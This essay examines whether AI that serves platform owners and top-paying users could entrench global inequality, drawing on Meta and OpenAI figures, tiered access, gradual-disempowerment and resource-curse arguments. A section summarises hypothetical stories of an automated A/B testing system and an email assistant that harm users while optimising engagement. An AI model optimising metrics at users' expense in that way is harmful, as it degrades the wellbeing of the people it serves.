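# Could AI that serves a few corporate platforms and their top users entrench global inequality without a catastrophe?

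## The scenario, step by step

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change the distribution of wealth and power through the companies that sell it. A small number of firms build the most capable AI systems, and several of them also run platforms, which are services where users, sellers, advertisers or developers reach one another under rules the owner sets. Facebook is a platform, and so is OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, now that it has advertisers as well as users. In this scenario, such firms use AI mainly to enlarge their platforms and to serve their top users, meaning the customers a platform has most reason to please because they pay the most or influence the most people. The firms give little weight to most other people's interests. The products work and output grows, with no attack, takeover or economic collapse, but a gap in income and influence opens that is very hard to close.

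The scenario is a causal chain, and the evidence for some of its links is much better than for others. As of late 2026 they stand roughly like this:

1. Firms use AI to make their platforms bigger and more profitable. (Observed, though the size of AI's contribution is uncertain.)
2. Growth brings money and data, which go into better AI. (Observed for money. The value of the extra data is harder to establish.)
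3. Improvements reach top users first. (Observed.)
4. Everyone else gets a weaker service, or none. (Observed, but the weaker service is itself improving.)
5. People and firms with the better service pull ahead of the rest. (Mostly a forecast.)
6. Those ahead use their gains to stay ahead. (Firms are certainly trying. That they will succeed, for decades and across the world, is a forecast.)

The scenario depends on the easily overlooked claim that better-served users pull ahead, because using a worse chatbot does not by itself make anyone poorer.

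### Growth, money and data

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, publishes figures relevant to the start of the chain. Its apps use AI to choose which posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. According to BestMediaInfo's *Meta posts $51.24 bn revenue in Q3*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that AI recommendations were raising engagement, with time spent up 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, Meta's text-based network, in the third quarter of 2025. Meta also showed 14% more ads than a year earlier, at an average price 10% higher.

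A year later Meta's quarterly revenue had grown a further 26%, to $64.6 billion, as Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Daily users of its apps had grown only 3%, to 3.64 billion. Meta therefore earned about 22% more per daily user than the year before, and most of its revenue growth came from existing users.

The company's statements make AI's contribution to this sound clearer than it is. Zuckerberg has a strong incentive to credit the investments, demand for advertising was strong anyway, and there is no AI-free version of Facebook for comparison. Still, AI seems to have helped, and the scenario does not need a precise figure.

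Meta's customers are mainly advertisers, who supplied about 98% of its revenue in the 2025 quarter. Its billions of daily users supply attention and a continuous record of what holds it. This record is the data in the chain. Meta can use it to see which recommendations kept people watching and adjust the next ones.

Much of the money goes back into AI. Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in a year, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta (2026) reported that its quarterly costs rose 68% and its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. Those costs included a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement, without which costs would have risen by about 36% and the margin would have been about 35%. The settlement, with 48 US states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health, is some evidence that states can still hold a platform of this size legally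 accountable.

Meta's history gives a reason to doubt that the spending buys a lasting lead. Zuckerberg described Muse Wonder, which Meta launched in 2026, as the company's first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Money and data evidently help, but Meta, with more than three billion daily users and a vast advertising income, still reached the frontier after younger firms that had started with neither.

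### Who gets the improvements

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 mostly in order of how much customers paid. Enterprise customers using OpenAI's cybersecurity platform got it first, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the subscribers left waiting, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Business customers and individuals paying $100 or $200 a month came next, ahead of those on the $20 Plus plan, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.

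The wait lasted only days, but the plans still differed afterwards in what they covered. Notebookcheck found that Plus subscribers could use Astra in OpenAI's agent for longer jobs and in its programming tool, but that the best model in their ordinary chat window was still an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists the chat version that runs on Astra as available only to organisations and to subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans.

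Free users get even less. OpenAI promises them unlimited everyday text chats but sets separate limits on file uploads, data analysis, voice and other tools (*ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*). They may also see ads. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, the company said it would test ads on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost plan, but keep its more expensive plans ad-free. By October 2026, researchers had begun to study which users see those ads (e.g. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*).

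Still, the free service is getting better. In August 2026, OpenAI dropped its limit on free text chats and, in the same announcement, gave subscribers an option that produces more reliable answers (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*, 2026). Both groups gained, but whether the gap between them grew or shrank depends on how much a more reliable answer is worth, which varies greatly between someone planning a meal and someone drafting a contract.

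In some cases, a security rule with a reasonable purpose can deny most people access to an AI model as effectively as a high price can. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells Claude Fable to the public and keeps Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, for trusted partners (Adorno, *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). The company had limited access to Mythos because the model is good at finding security flaws in software (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to roll back public access to Mythos 5, then let the company supply it to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). A bank in Lagos could not have bought access under that approval, because it covered American organisations.

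None of these arrangements shows that better-served users gain at other people's expense. That can happen only if they compete or bargain with each other, as when two sellers bid for one customer or a tenant and a landlord negotiate a lease. The worry is strongest for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a person or firm, because an agent may have to compete or bargain with someone else's agent. Such contests could soon be common. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in August 2026, and by October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had accounts, Veiga reported.

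### Which inequality, and when it is entrenched

"Global inequality" covers both within-country inequality, the gap among people inside one country, and between-country inequality, the gap in average income between countries. The two can move in opposite directions, and AI's effect on inequality can be truthfully reported in several ways. Suppose average income is $60,000 in a rich country and $6,000 in a poor one, and AI raises the rich country's average by half and doubles the poor one's. The ratio between them falls from 10 to 7.5, but the difference in dollars grows from $54,000 to $78,000. If the poor country's whole gain goes to its richest tenth, the other nine-tenths of its people are no better off.

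The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours is among those most worried about AI and power, yet its *Extreme power concentration* notes that global income inequality is falling, that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and that no company earns as much as 1%. It also notes that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. The scenario would have to halt or reverse the current fall in global inequality.

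A gap can also be large without being entrenched. Entrenchment means that a gap becomes hard to reverse because those ahead gain the means to stay ahead. If a leader has ten times a follower's income but grows by 3% a year while the follower grows by 8%, the follower catches up in about 49 years. But if the leader's size lets it grow faster than the follower, because it can buy more chips, hire the best people or shape the rules, the ratio never falls, even if it started at two to one. Whether a gap will last therefore depends less on its size than on growth rates and whether being ahead raises them.

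### Why nobody has to intend it

Each step in the chain can come from people doing their ordinary jobs, without any of them wanting a more unequal world. A manager who gives a new model to customers who pay $200 before those who pay $20 may simply be rationing compute, the chips and processing time that firms need to train and run AI. An advertiser pays for whatever sells. An official who keeps a dangerous model off the open market is trying to prevent attacks.

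The platform scenario can happen even if AI systems do exactly what their owners and best customers ask. Much research on AI risk instead concerns systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Better methods for making AI follow instructions would not reduce the inequality in the platform scenario, and could make it worse if the instructions that count come from a narrow group.

The gap would build up gradually through product releases and quarterly results, with no decisive day. That is more like the accumulating catastrophes that some risk researchers distinguish from sudden ones, and it differs from routes to concentrated power that involve seizing a state. 80,000 Hours discusses both automated military coups and slower economic forces, such as governments losing their financial reason to serve citizens once AI companies provide most of the tax revenue. The platform scenario involves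 only the economic forces.

### Two early statements

Researchers described most of this chain before the products existed. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) asked which effects of AI might still matter a century or more from now, and listed power and inequality among five areas where such effects seemed possible. They worried mainly about a feedback loop in which firms with more data, computing power and talent build more effective products, win a larger market share, and are then well placed to gain still more of all three. They saw a similar pattern among countries, where wealthier ones can invest more in AI and so benefit sooner.

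They then extended the argument from markets to society. If the rich and powerful keep reaping AI's benefits while the poor lack access and bear more of the harms, cycles of inequality become even harder to break. Clarke and Whittlestone distinguished a sudden gain in power from a gradual one. They compared the sudden kind to the Spanish conquests in the Americas. For the gradual kind, they imagined automation reducing the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital) to nearly zero. The platform scenario is also gradual, but milder, because it can happen while most people still have jobs.

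The survey called the direction of inequality unclear. It said AI-driven growth could plausibly reduce poverty a great deal, but reported difficulty finding any literature on how AI might reduce inequality in a lasting way. The loop was a hypothesis taken from earlier writing. Meta's late arrival at the frontier is evidence against its simplest form, in which whoever has the most users wins.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) followed a year later from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Most of it deals with engineered pandemics, war, accidents and AI systems that escape control, but a short passage argues that AI could entrench corporate power. Companies might use AI to manipulate customers into spending more, even at the expense of their wellbeing, and might gain enough political influence to drown out citizens. The passage adds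 that if only a few people control AI, the result could be "the most severe economic and power inequality in human history".

That passage is in a chapter on malicious use, and it describes firms that may know they are doing harm. The chapter on competition describes a mechanism that fits the platform scenario better. Recommendation algorithms that hook users raise screen time, so platforms keep and refine them and drop those that fail to hold attention. Platforms that refuse to work this way lose ground to those that accept it. As this repeats, addictive products spread whether or not anyone set out to build them. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that competition also produces more useful goods, but they object that those who benefit most from economic activity have a reason to disregard harm to others.

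To prevent terrorism, they also recommended restricting access to the most dangerous systems and screening customers, but they conceded that keeping powerful AI in few hands could deepen inequalities of power. This conflict has since arisen in practice, for example with the US government's list of trusted organisations for Mythos 5.

### Three views and the questions between them

Some people expect platforms to favour the users who pay the most and have the most influence. On this view, AI improves for nearly everyone, but firms aim the improvements at these top users, who then use their better tools to take a growing share of income and attention.

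Others start from the labour market and expect the owners of AI to stop needing most people's work. As the share of income going to workers fell, most people would lose influence over the economy, even if their living standards held or rose. Some researchers see this relative disempowerment as one part of a broader gradual disempowerment of humanity.

The more hopeful view is that competition and public institutions will spread the gains. Rival firms and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would make capable AI cheap, and governments would tax or regulate much of the power that stayed concentrated.

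People who hold these views can agree on nearly everything that has happened so far and still part on six questions:

- Who controls the strongest AI, and does control of the best models matter much if slightly older ones are cheap?
- Does a better AI agent give its user an edge over other people, or mostly save time?
- Are poorer countries catching up, both in income and in their say over how firms build and govern AI?
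- Could the gap last, given how often leading technology firms have lost their lead?
- Can the gains cross borders, when the taxes and welfare systems that redistribute income are almost all national?
- How bad would the outcome be if most people were richer than today but had little influence?

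## The view that platforms will favour the users who pay and influence most

A company that owns a platform has commercial reasons to work first on the problems of the customers who bring in the most money. It also has reason to favour influential users. A footballer with 50 million followers may pay Instagram nothing but could take a large audience to a rival, so Meta has a reason to keep the footballer happy that it does not have for any one follower. People who hold this view think AI will make this long-standing favouritism matter much more, because platforms will increasingly be handing out the ability to get work done.

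This view, which no single author holds in full, draws on critics of the technology industry, who mostly write about power, and on AI safety researchers, who mostly write about what automated systems end up optimising.

### The case against platform power

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) make one of the fullest versions of the critics' case in *Artificial Power*, published by the AI Now Institute, which researches the AI industry. They argue that AI mostly strengthens firms that were already rich in data, computing power and money, because large models need all three. The startups that looked like challengers came to depend on those firms. The institute reported that, as of mid-2025, OpenAI was spending more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services and owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue.

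The institute argues that cheaper models do not threaten this arrangement, because they help whoever controls access to customers. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a strong model that had taken far less compute to build. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound. If many firms can make a good model, the scarce asset is an app that a billion people already open every day. Google, for example, could offer its Gemini model to everyone who used its search engine, and a US court had found that it held an illegal monopoly in search.

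Economists use the word "rent" for income that comes from controlling something other people need, beyond what it costs to supply. Suppose a shop makes a $100 sale to a customer it can reach only through one platform, and its other costs are $70. The platform can charge the shop up to $30. If handling the sale costs the platform $2, up to $28 of that fee is rent. A shop that can reach its customers another way will pay much less, so the platform can gain most from users who cannot leave and has most reason to offer better terms to those who can. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, warn that AI is concentrating control of infrastructure in a "rentership" model. They assume throughout that the AI systems do what people want.

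An earlier critique, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), objected that the pursuit of human-level AI puts vast resources under the control of a few engineers. In a single year, they wrote, Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI in GPT-3, an early language model, with a staff of about 150. That is nearly $7 million per employee, roughly the ratio of Soviet investment in 1975 to the staff of the state planning agency. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's engineers were not planning a national economy, but they were making choices about a widely used technology with almost no outside say. Siddarth and colleagues expected both the benefits of AI and the power to make decisions about it to become more concentrated unless someone deliberately built democratic controls.

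The research institute Data & Society (2026) noted that nine of the world's ten most valuable companies are technology firms that have invested in generative AI. Share prices reflect what investors expect firms to earn, so the ranking is partly a forecast of these firms' power.

Some of the critics' claims now look mistaken. In 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote that AI had no profitable uses yet, when Meta's advertising business was already a likely counterexample. Siddarth and colleagues called the pursuit of human-level AI unproductive shortly before the systems became much more capable. The critics' argument about power doesn't depend on these claims, because a firm can collect rent on a mediocre product if people have no alternative. The platform scenario, however, requires a good product, because top users would gain little from having the best paid AI if it barely worked.

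### How the growth loop works

Clarke and Whittlestone described a feedback loop in which users supply data, the data improves the service, and the better service attracts more users. A rival with fewer users has less evidence of what people want, so it makes worse guesses and struggles to attract the users whose data would improve them.

The more data a platform has, the less it gains from adding more. Suppose 1% of people click on an advertisement and the platform wants to estimate that share. After 10,000 showings, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points, and after a million, by about 0.01. The platform needs a hundred times the data for ten times the precision because the error falls with the square root of the number of observations. A platform of Meta's size probably learns almost nothing about popular English-language videos from one more viewer, though it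 may still learn a lot about rare tastes and smaller languages.

Data aside, social networks also grow because people join the ones their friends use. Chatbots mostly lack this advantage, since someone can switch from ChatGPT to Claude without persuading anyone else to move. Switching may become harder as assistants store years of a user's preferences and connect to their email, calendar and bank. A huge audience also lets a firm sell whatever model it has, though it did not bring Meta to the frontier early.

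Some users affect the feedback loop more than others. People who use a service heavily produce more of the data used to improve it, so it tends to get better at the things they do. If the firm keeps whatever changes raise revenue, a customer who spends $500 a month affects those decisions far more than one who spends nothing.

### When testing for growth rewards harm

Firms often decide which changes to keep by A/B testing. They show one version to a random group of users and another version to a second group, compare the groups on a chosen measure such as time spent or revenue, and keep the version that does better. Software can run many of these tests without anyone examining the changes closely. The method is very good at raising the chosen measure, but it gives a firm no information about effects it did not measure.

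*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, includes a fictional story called "Harmful A/B Testing". In the story, a company named X-corp lets an automated system test new settings to gain users. The system arrives at settings that attract users by leading existing ones to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether users benefit, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an audit by an outside non-profit. The auditors cannot understand the testing system, and no regulation requires X-corp to make it understandable. They find no fault, and X-corp keeps growing and harming its users.

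Another of Critch and Russell's stories shows how such harm could begin without anyone noticing. An email assistant suggests replies and explains its reasons. Users accept more suggestions when the explanation makes them nervous about offending someone, so the assistant gradually adds more of these warnings. After some years, a large part of the population is anxious and distrustful. The company measures how often people use the product but never asks how they feel about their email, and Critch and Russell point out that people can use a technology often without benefiting from it.

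Critch and Russell class the email story as an accident and the X-corp story as wilful indifference, because X-corp's managers had heard the complaints. A firm may at first miss a harm because it doesn't measure it, and later avoid measuring it because the findings could cost it money. Critch and Russell want technology companies with many users to keep records of how they affect people's wellbeing, and to be examined continually, as food and drug companies are.

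Both stories are hypothetical, but there is some reason to expect milder versions in practice. Siddarth and colleagues argue that clicks and time spent correlate poorly with customers' satisfaction or their intention to return. But that poor correlation also gives a firm a selfish reason to look for the harm, because a platform that annoys its users for long enough should lose them, unless they have nowhere else to go.

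### Whose satisfaction counts

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard expressed the choice of whom to serve as a formula. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that a powerful AI should aim for the future that people would, on average, rate highest:

U(z) = Σ u(d, z) / |D|, summing over every person d in D

Here z is a possible future, D is the set of people whose ratings count, |D| is the number of those people, and u(d, z) is the rating from 0 to 1 that person d would give that future. Nobody could rate every possible future, so the AI would learn a model of each person and use it to predict that person's ratings. The limits of 0 and 1 stop anyone from dominating the total by feeling more strongly than others, which Hibbard compared to "one person, one vote".

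Hibbard also suggested giving more weight to gains for the least satisfied, by passing each rating through a function that rises steeply at first, then flattens. With a square root, for example, raising a rating from 0.04 to 0.09 adds 0.1 to the sum, while raising one from 0.81 to 0.86 adds less than 0.03. Hibbard compared this to progressive taxation.

An AI that serves private interests can use nearly the same formula. Its builders might restrict D to the people who own the system, and replace the equal votes with weights c(d) that add up to 1, perhaps in proportion to each owner's shares:

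U(z) = Σ c(d) × u(d, z)

In the extreme case, D contains one person. Hibbard expected unequal weights to create extreme inequality, though this presumably depends on how much of the economy such systems run. Hibbard also expected these systems to watch the general population, because knowing more about people outside D could help them serve their owners better, unless the owners valued other people's privacy.

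The weights can decide the outcome even when everyone remains in D. Suppose a platform has 1,000 customers and enough staff to build one new feature. Ten customers would pay $200 each for the first option, and the other 990 would pay $1 each for the second. The platform should build the first if it goes by revenue, since that brings in $2,000 against $990, but the second if it goes by the number of customers who benefit. Suppose also, in Hibbard's terms, that the first feature would raise the rating of each of the ten by 0.5, and the second would raise the rating of each of the 990 by 0.1.

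| Whose ratings count | Gain from the feature for the ten | Gain from the feature for the 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, equally | 0.005 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's, weighted by what they would pay | 0.334 | 0.033 |
| Only the ten's (if they owned the platform, say) | 0.5 | 0 |

When people are weighted by money, the ten customers hold 67% of the total weight, though they make up only 1% of the people. With these ratings, the platform builds their feature as long as they hold more than a sixth of the weight.

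How much people would pay for something depends on both how much they want it and how much money they have. A surgeon who offers $200 for faster answers may put them to excellent use, but a farmer who can spare only $1 may want a different feature just as badly.

The platform in this example had to choose only because it could build just one feature. If each feature cost $500 and the platform had enough staff, it would build both at a profit. At $1,500 each, it would build only the first. AI is making software cheaper to write, so firms should find it worthwhile to serve many small or poor groups that they now neglect. Compute is a harder constraint, because a chip serving one customer cannot serve another at the same time.

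### Favouritism at Meta

Meta's cross-check programme was one of the best-documented schemes for treating prominent users differently. When Meta's systems flagged an ordinary user's post as breaking the rules, the company usually removed it at once, but flagged posts from users on the cross-check list stayed up until a person had reviewed them. The programme covered millions of accounts belonging to celebrities, politicians and other influential people, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Meta Oversight Board calls for overhaul of controversial 'cross-check' system for VIPs*. Its extent became public in 2021, when the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal documents.

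Meta built its cross-check system to avoid removing posts by mistake, as it explained in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). Mistakes were a real problem because Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million errors a day.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hold the company accountable for such decisions, concluded in December 2022 that cross-check served business concerns more directly than the human rights commitments Meta had cited. Business partners and government leaders had clearer routes onto the lists than journalists and civil society groups did. Reviews took more than five days on average, so a post that broke the rules could stay up while it was spreading fastest. Listed users were also much more likely to reach reviewers who could apply all of Meta's rules,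 including the exceptions. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check made decisions more accurate.

The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta put speech that matters for human rights ahead of business partners, hide severe violations during review, and publicly mark the accounts of some protected groups. Meta promised changes that would make the system "more effective, accountable and equitable". Meta last updated its public case page in October 2024.

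Meta also had "guardrails" for advertising accounts that spent more than $1,500 a day, according to 2023 documents obtained by the Financial Times (Search Engine Land's *Meta gave special content moderation treatment to top advertisers*). As in the other scheme, these accounts went to human reviewers instead of the automated moderation that other users got. Meta replied that the practice was public knowledge, prevented wrongful flagging and did not give the biggest spenders free rein (GRIP's *Meta defends using “guardrails” to protect its high spending advertisers*).

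Users can lose money when a platform wrongly leaves a fraudulent advertiser's account open. In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* reported from internal documents that Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

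Influence, as well as spending, affected whom Meta protected from scams. In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams might upset public figures and advertisers. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports about scam messages. In late 2024, according to Reuters, executives proposed focusing enforcement on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. Under that proposal, people in countries with weak regulators would presumably have waited longer for protection, so favouritism within one company can create inequality between countries.

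The documents also describe a real case that is similar to the X-corp story but milder. Meta's system personalises ads based on people's interests, so someone who clicked on a scam ad was likely to see more of them.

Meta objected that the documents gave a selective and distorted picture. It described the 0.15% figure as a revenue projection with no hard limit, and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Leaked documents tend to show a company at its worst, but Meta acknowledged and defended both cross-check and the advertiser guardrails, so the main dispute over those is whether the unequal treatment was justified.

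### What customers get in 2026

AI companies openly rank customers by the price of their subscriptions. *ChatGPT gratis* (Medina, 2026) lists OpenAI's prices in Mexico in November 2026, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* gives the dollar prices of its most expensive personal plans.

| ChatGPT plan | Monthly price | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Nothing | Unlimited text chat; separate caps on files, images, voice and in-depth research; may carry ads |
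| Go | 110 pesos in Mexico | Low-cost plan; may carry ads |
| Plus | $20, or 399 pesos in Mexico | No ads; the newest model only in some tools |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Pro models |
| Pro 200 | $200 | More usage than Pro 100 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | Most usage; the only plan with Astra Ultrafast |

OpenAI raised the top of this range in late September by introducing the $500 plan, and from 30 October it halved the usage that existing $200 subscribers got for the same price (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). OpenAI attributed the lower allowance to its increasingly efficient models. Each unit of usage may now get more done, but subscribers can't easily check. Someone paying $2,400 a year had been among the customers with the most access and now ranked below everyone on the $500 plan.

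These prices take a larger share of income in poorer countries. The two countries imagined earlier have average incomes of $60,000 and $6,000. A year of Plus costs $240, which is 0.4% of the average income in the rich country and 4% in the poor one. A year of Pro 500 costs $6,000, which is 10% of the average income in the rich country and 100% in the poor one.

Companies can get priority over even these subscribers, as some did at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. One contract with a large employer can be worth thousands of personal subscriptions, so an AI provider short of compute has reason to serve the employer first.

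People on the cheapest plans increasingly see ads in exchange for free or low-priced access. *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced ads for Free and Go users in India. The company said advertisers would not see users' chats or personal details, and that it would keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

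Advertising gives free users some weight in the firm's decisions. In the example of the two features, if advertisers paid $2 to reach each of the 990 customers who use the second feature, it would bring in $2,970 in total, more than the first. But advertisers pay for likely buyers, so a free user's weight still depends on having money to spend. Advertisers also become clients of the firm, and what they want users to see may differ from what users want to see.

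### Do premium customers pay for everyone else?

Defenders of tiered pricing reply that the top users' payments fund the free service. Training a model costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion. If businesses and $500 subscribers cover most of that cost, the firm can offer the same model, or a slightly older one, to everyone else for little more than the cost of running it. Charging everyone the same price might leave the poorest users without access. OpenAI's removal of the limit on free text chats in August 2026 fits this argument.

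The reply holds when free users bring in more money than it costs to serve them. In a made-up example, a firm has 100 free users, and text chat costs it 50 cents a month for each, or $50 in total. If ads earn 30 cents from each user, and three users upgrade to a plan that yields $10 of profit each, the firm takes in $60 and wants as many free users as it can get. But if all 100 also use images, voice and in-depth research, and the cost rises to $3 each, the firm spends $300 to earn the same $60. Such a firm would offer unlimited text and ration the other tools, as OpenAI does.

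However, investors rather than premium customers may be paying for the free service. In 2025 the AI Now Institute described AI companies as losing money on every user they gained. Investors will eventually want a return, through higher prices, more ads or tighter limits, so the generosity of a free plan today is a poor guide to how generous it will be once its users depend on it.

The subsidy from paying users to free ones is also weakest where the platform scenario is most worrying. When chips are scarce, each answer to a free user takes compute that could have served a paying one, and the most capable agents use the most compute. Premium revenue doesn't help the public use a model that a developer or government keeps off the open market. And although a landlord's subscription helps pay for a tenant's free chatbot as well as the landlord's own, the landlord still has the better one, even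 if the tenant's may be excellent by last year's standards.

Finally, a platform needs to gain something from its free users. One more person's data is worth little to a platform that already has a billion users, so most of a free user's value lies in what they might buy from the platform or its advertisers. Most people can buy things because they earn wages, and if those wages fell away, the platform would have much less reason to serve them for free.

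## The view that owners will stop needing most people's work

Employers, governments and platforms have practical reasons to care about ordinary people, because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Some researchers think this need explains much of how well modern societies treat their members, and that AI could remove it. On their view, someone with an excellent AI assistant could still lose out, because nobody would need to hire them.

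### Why institutions serve people

The fullest version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They wanted to show that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They argue from six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
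2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harming people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Failures spread from one system to another. A rich industry can buy political influence, for example, and use it to get richer.
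6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people may lose the ability to command resources or affect events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the influence that people have without trying. Someone in a rich country can easily buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all wanted to earn a living, and can afford it because the buyer is paid for working too. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income.

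Governments depend on people in similar ways. A government funded by income tax has a reason to educate future taxpayers. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, so a government takes a risk if it mistreats the families they come from. Automating the police and army would reduce that risk.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace workers with AI. A firm can copy an AI system in moments but must wait years for a person to train. It also pays payroll taxes and follows safety rules for its employees that mostly don't apply to software. As people come to expect AI to do a job, fewer of them will train for it, which makes replacement more likely.

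The obvious remedy is to tax AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, but in many democracies they vote in large numbers and receive generous pensions. However, they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and it is hard to know how retired people would fare without those workers.

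### Oil states as a precedent

Drago and Laine (2025) make a narrower argument, mostly about money, in *The Intelligence Curse*. The name comes from the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse in the long run than others. The economist Paul Krugman calls that idea "familiar though controversial". A government that gets its income from oil gains little revenue from better schools, and Drago and Laine expect the same of governments and firms that get their income from AI. Parents may still want human teachers, but the state will have less reason to fund a school whose pupils will never pay much tax.

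Drago and Laine's best evidence, a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, also shows the limits of the theory. Each country took in slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Oil money evidently did not determine how the two rulers treated their people. Drago and Laine quote the researchers Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt. But Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

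Their other examples vary in quality. The Democratic Republic of Congo has some $24 trillion in untapped minerals and is very poor, but untapped minerals bring its rulers no revenue, and the World Bank attributes the poverty largely to war and misrule. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen, but it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found the oil. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the political curse may exist only in some times and places, since the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic.

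The oil record therefore gives established democracies some grounds for hope, but much less to other countries. Norway's fund belongs to Norwegians, and a country that handled AI wealth equally well could still leave the rest of the world behind.

AI also differs from oil in ways that could make the curse worse. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. Sufficiently capable AI could do those jobs too.

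### What a falling labour share does to wages

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and the owners of capital get 40. AI then raises output to 300 but cuts workers' share from 60% to 10%. Total wages fall by half, from 60 to 30, while capital income rises from 40 to 270.

Whether this could happen depends on how AI changes production. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, use a standard formula:

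Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is capital's share of income, which one can also read as the share of tasks that machines do. Automation raises α. If there are nine units of capital per worker (in units where the new technology pays once each worker has more than one), raising α from 0.4 to 0.9 produces the example above. On the way, wages go up before they go down:

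| Labour share | Output | Wages | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 45% | 139 | 63 | 76 |
| 30% | 193 | 58 | 135 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |

At first, the growth in output more than makes up for labour's smaller share. In this formula, wages peak when the labour share equals 1/ln(K/L), or about 46% here. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove for a broader class of economies that the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. They conclude that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a future in which wages grow before they collapse, so a few years of rising wages would be consistent with either account.

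The example also holds the amount of capital fixed, which is unrealistic. By the last row, each machine earns nearly seven times as much as before, so owners have a strong incentive to build more. More capital per worker raises wages. If the capital stock grew to slightly more than double its size, output would reach 600 and wages would return to 60.

Korinek and Stiglitz accept that in a simple model with only capital and labour, workers must gain in the long run if savers keep demanding the same return. They give two ways workers could miss out. The gains might go to the owners of something that nobody can produce more of, such as land. Or machines might become perfect substitutes for people, and then a worker could earn no more than it costs to have a machine do the same job.

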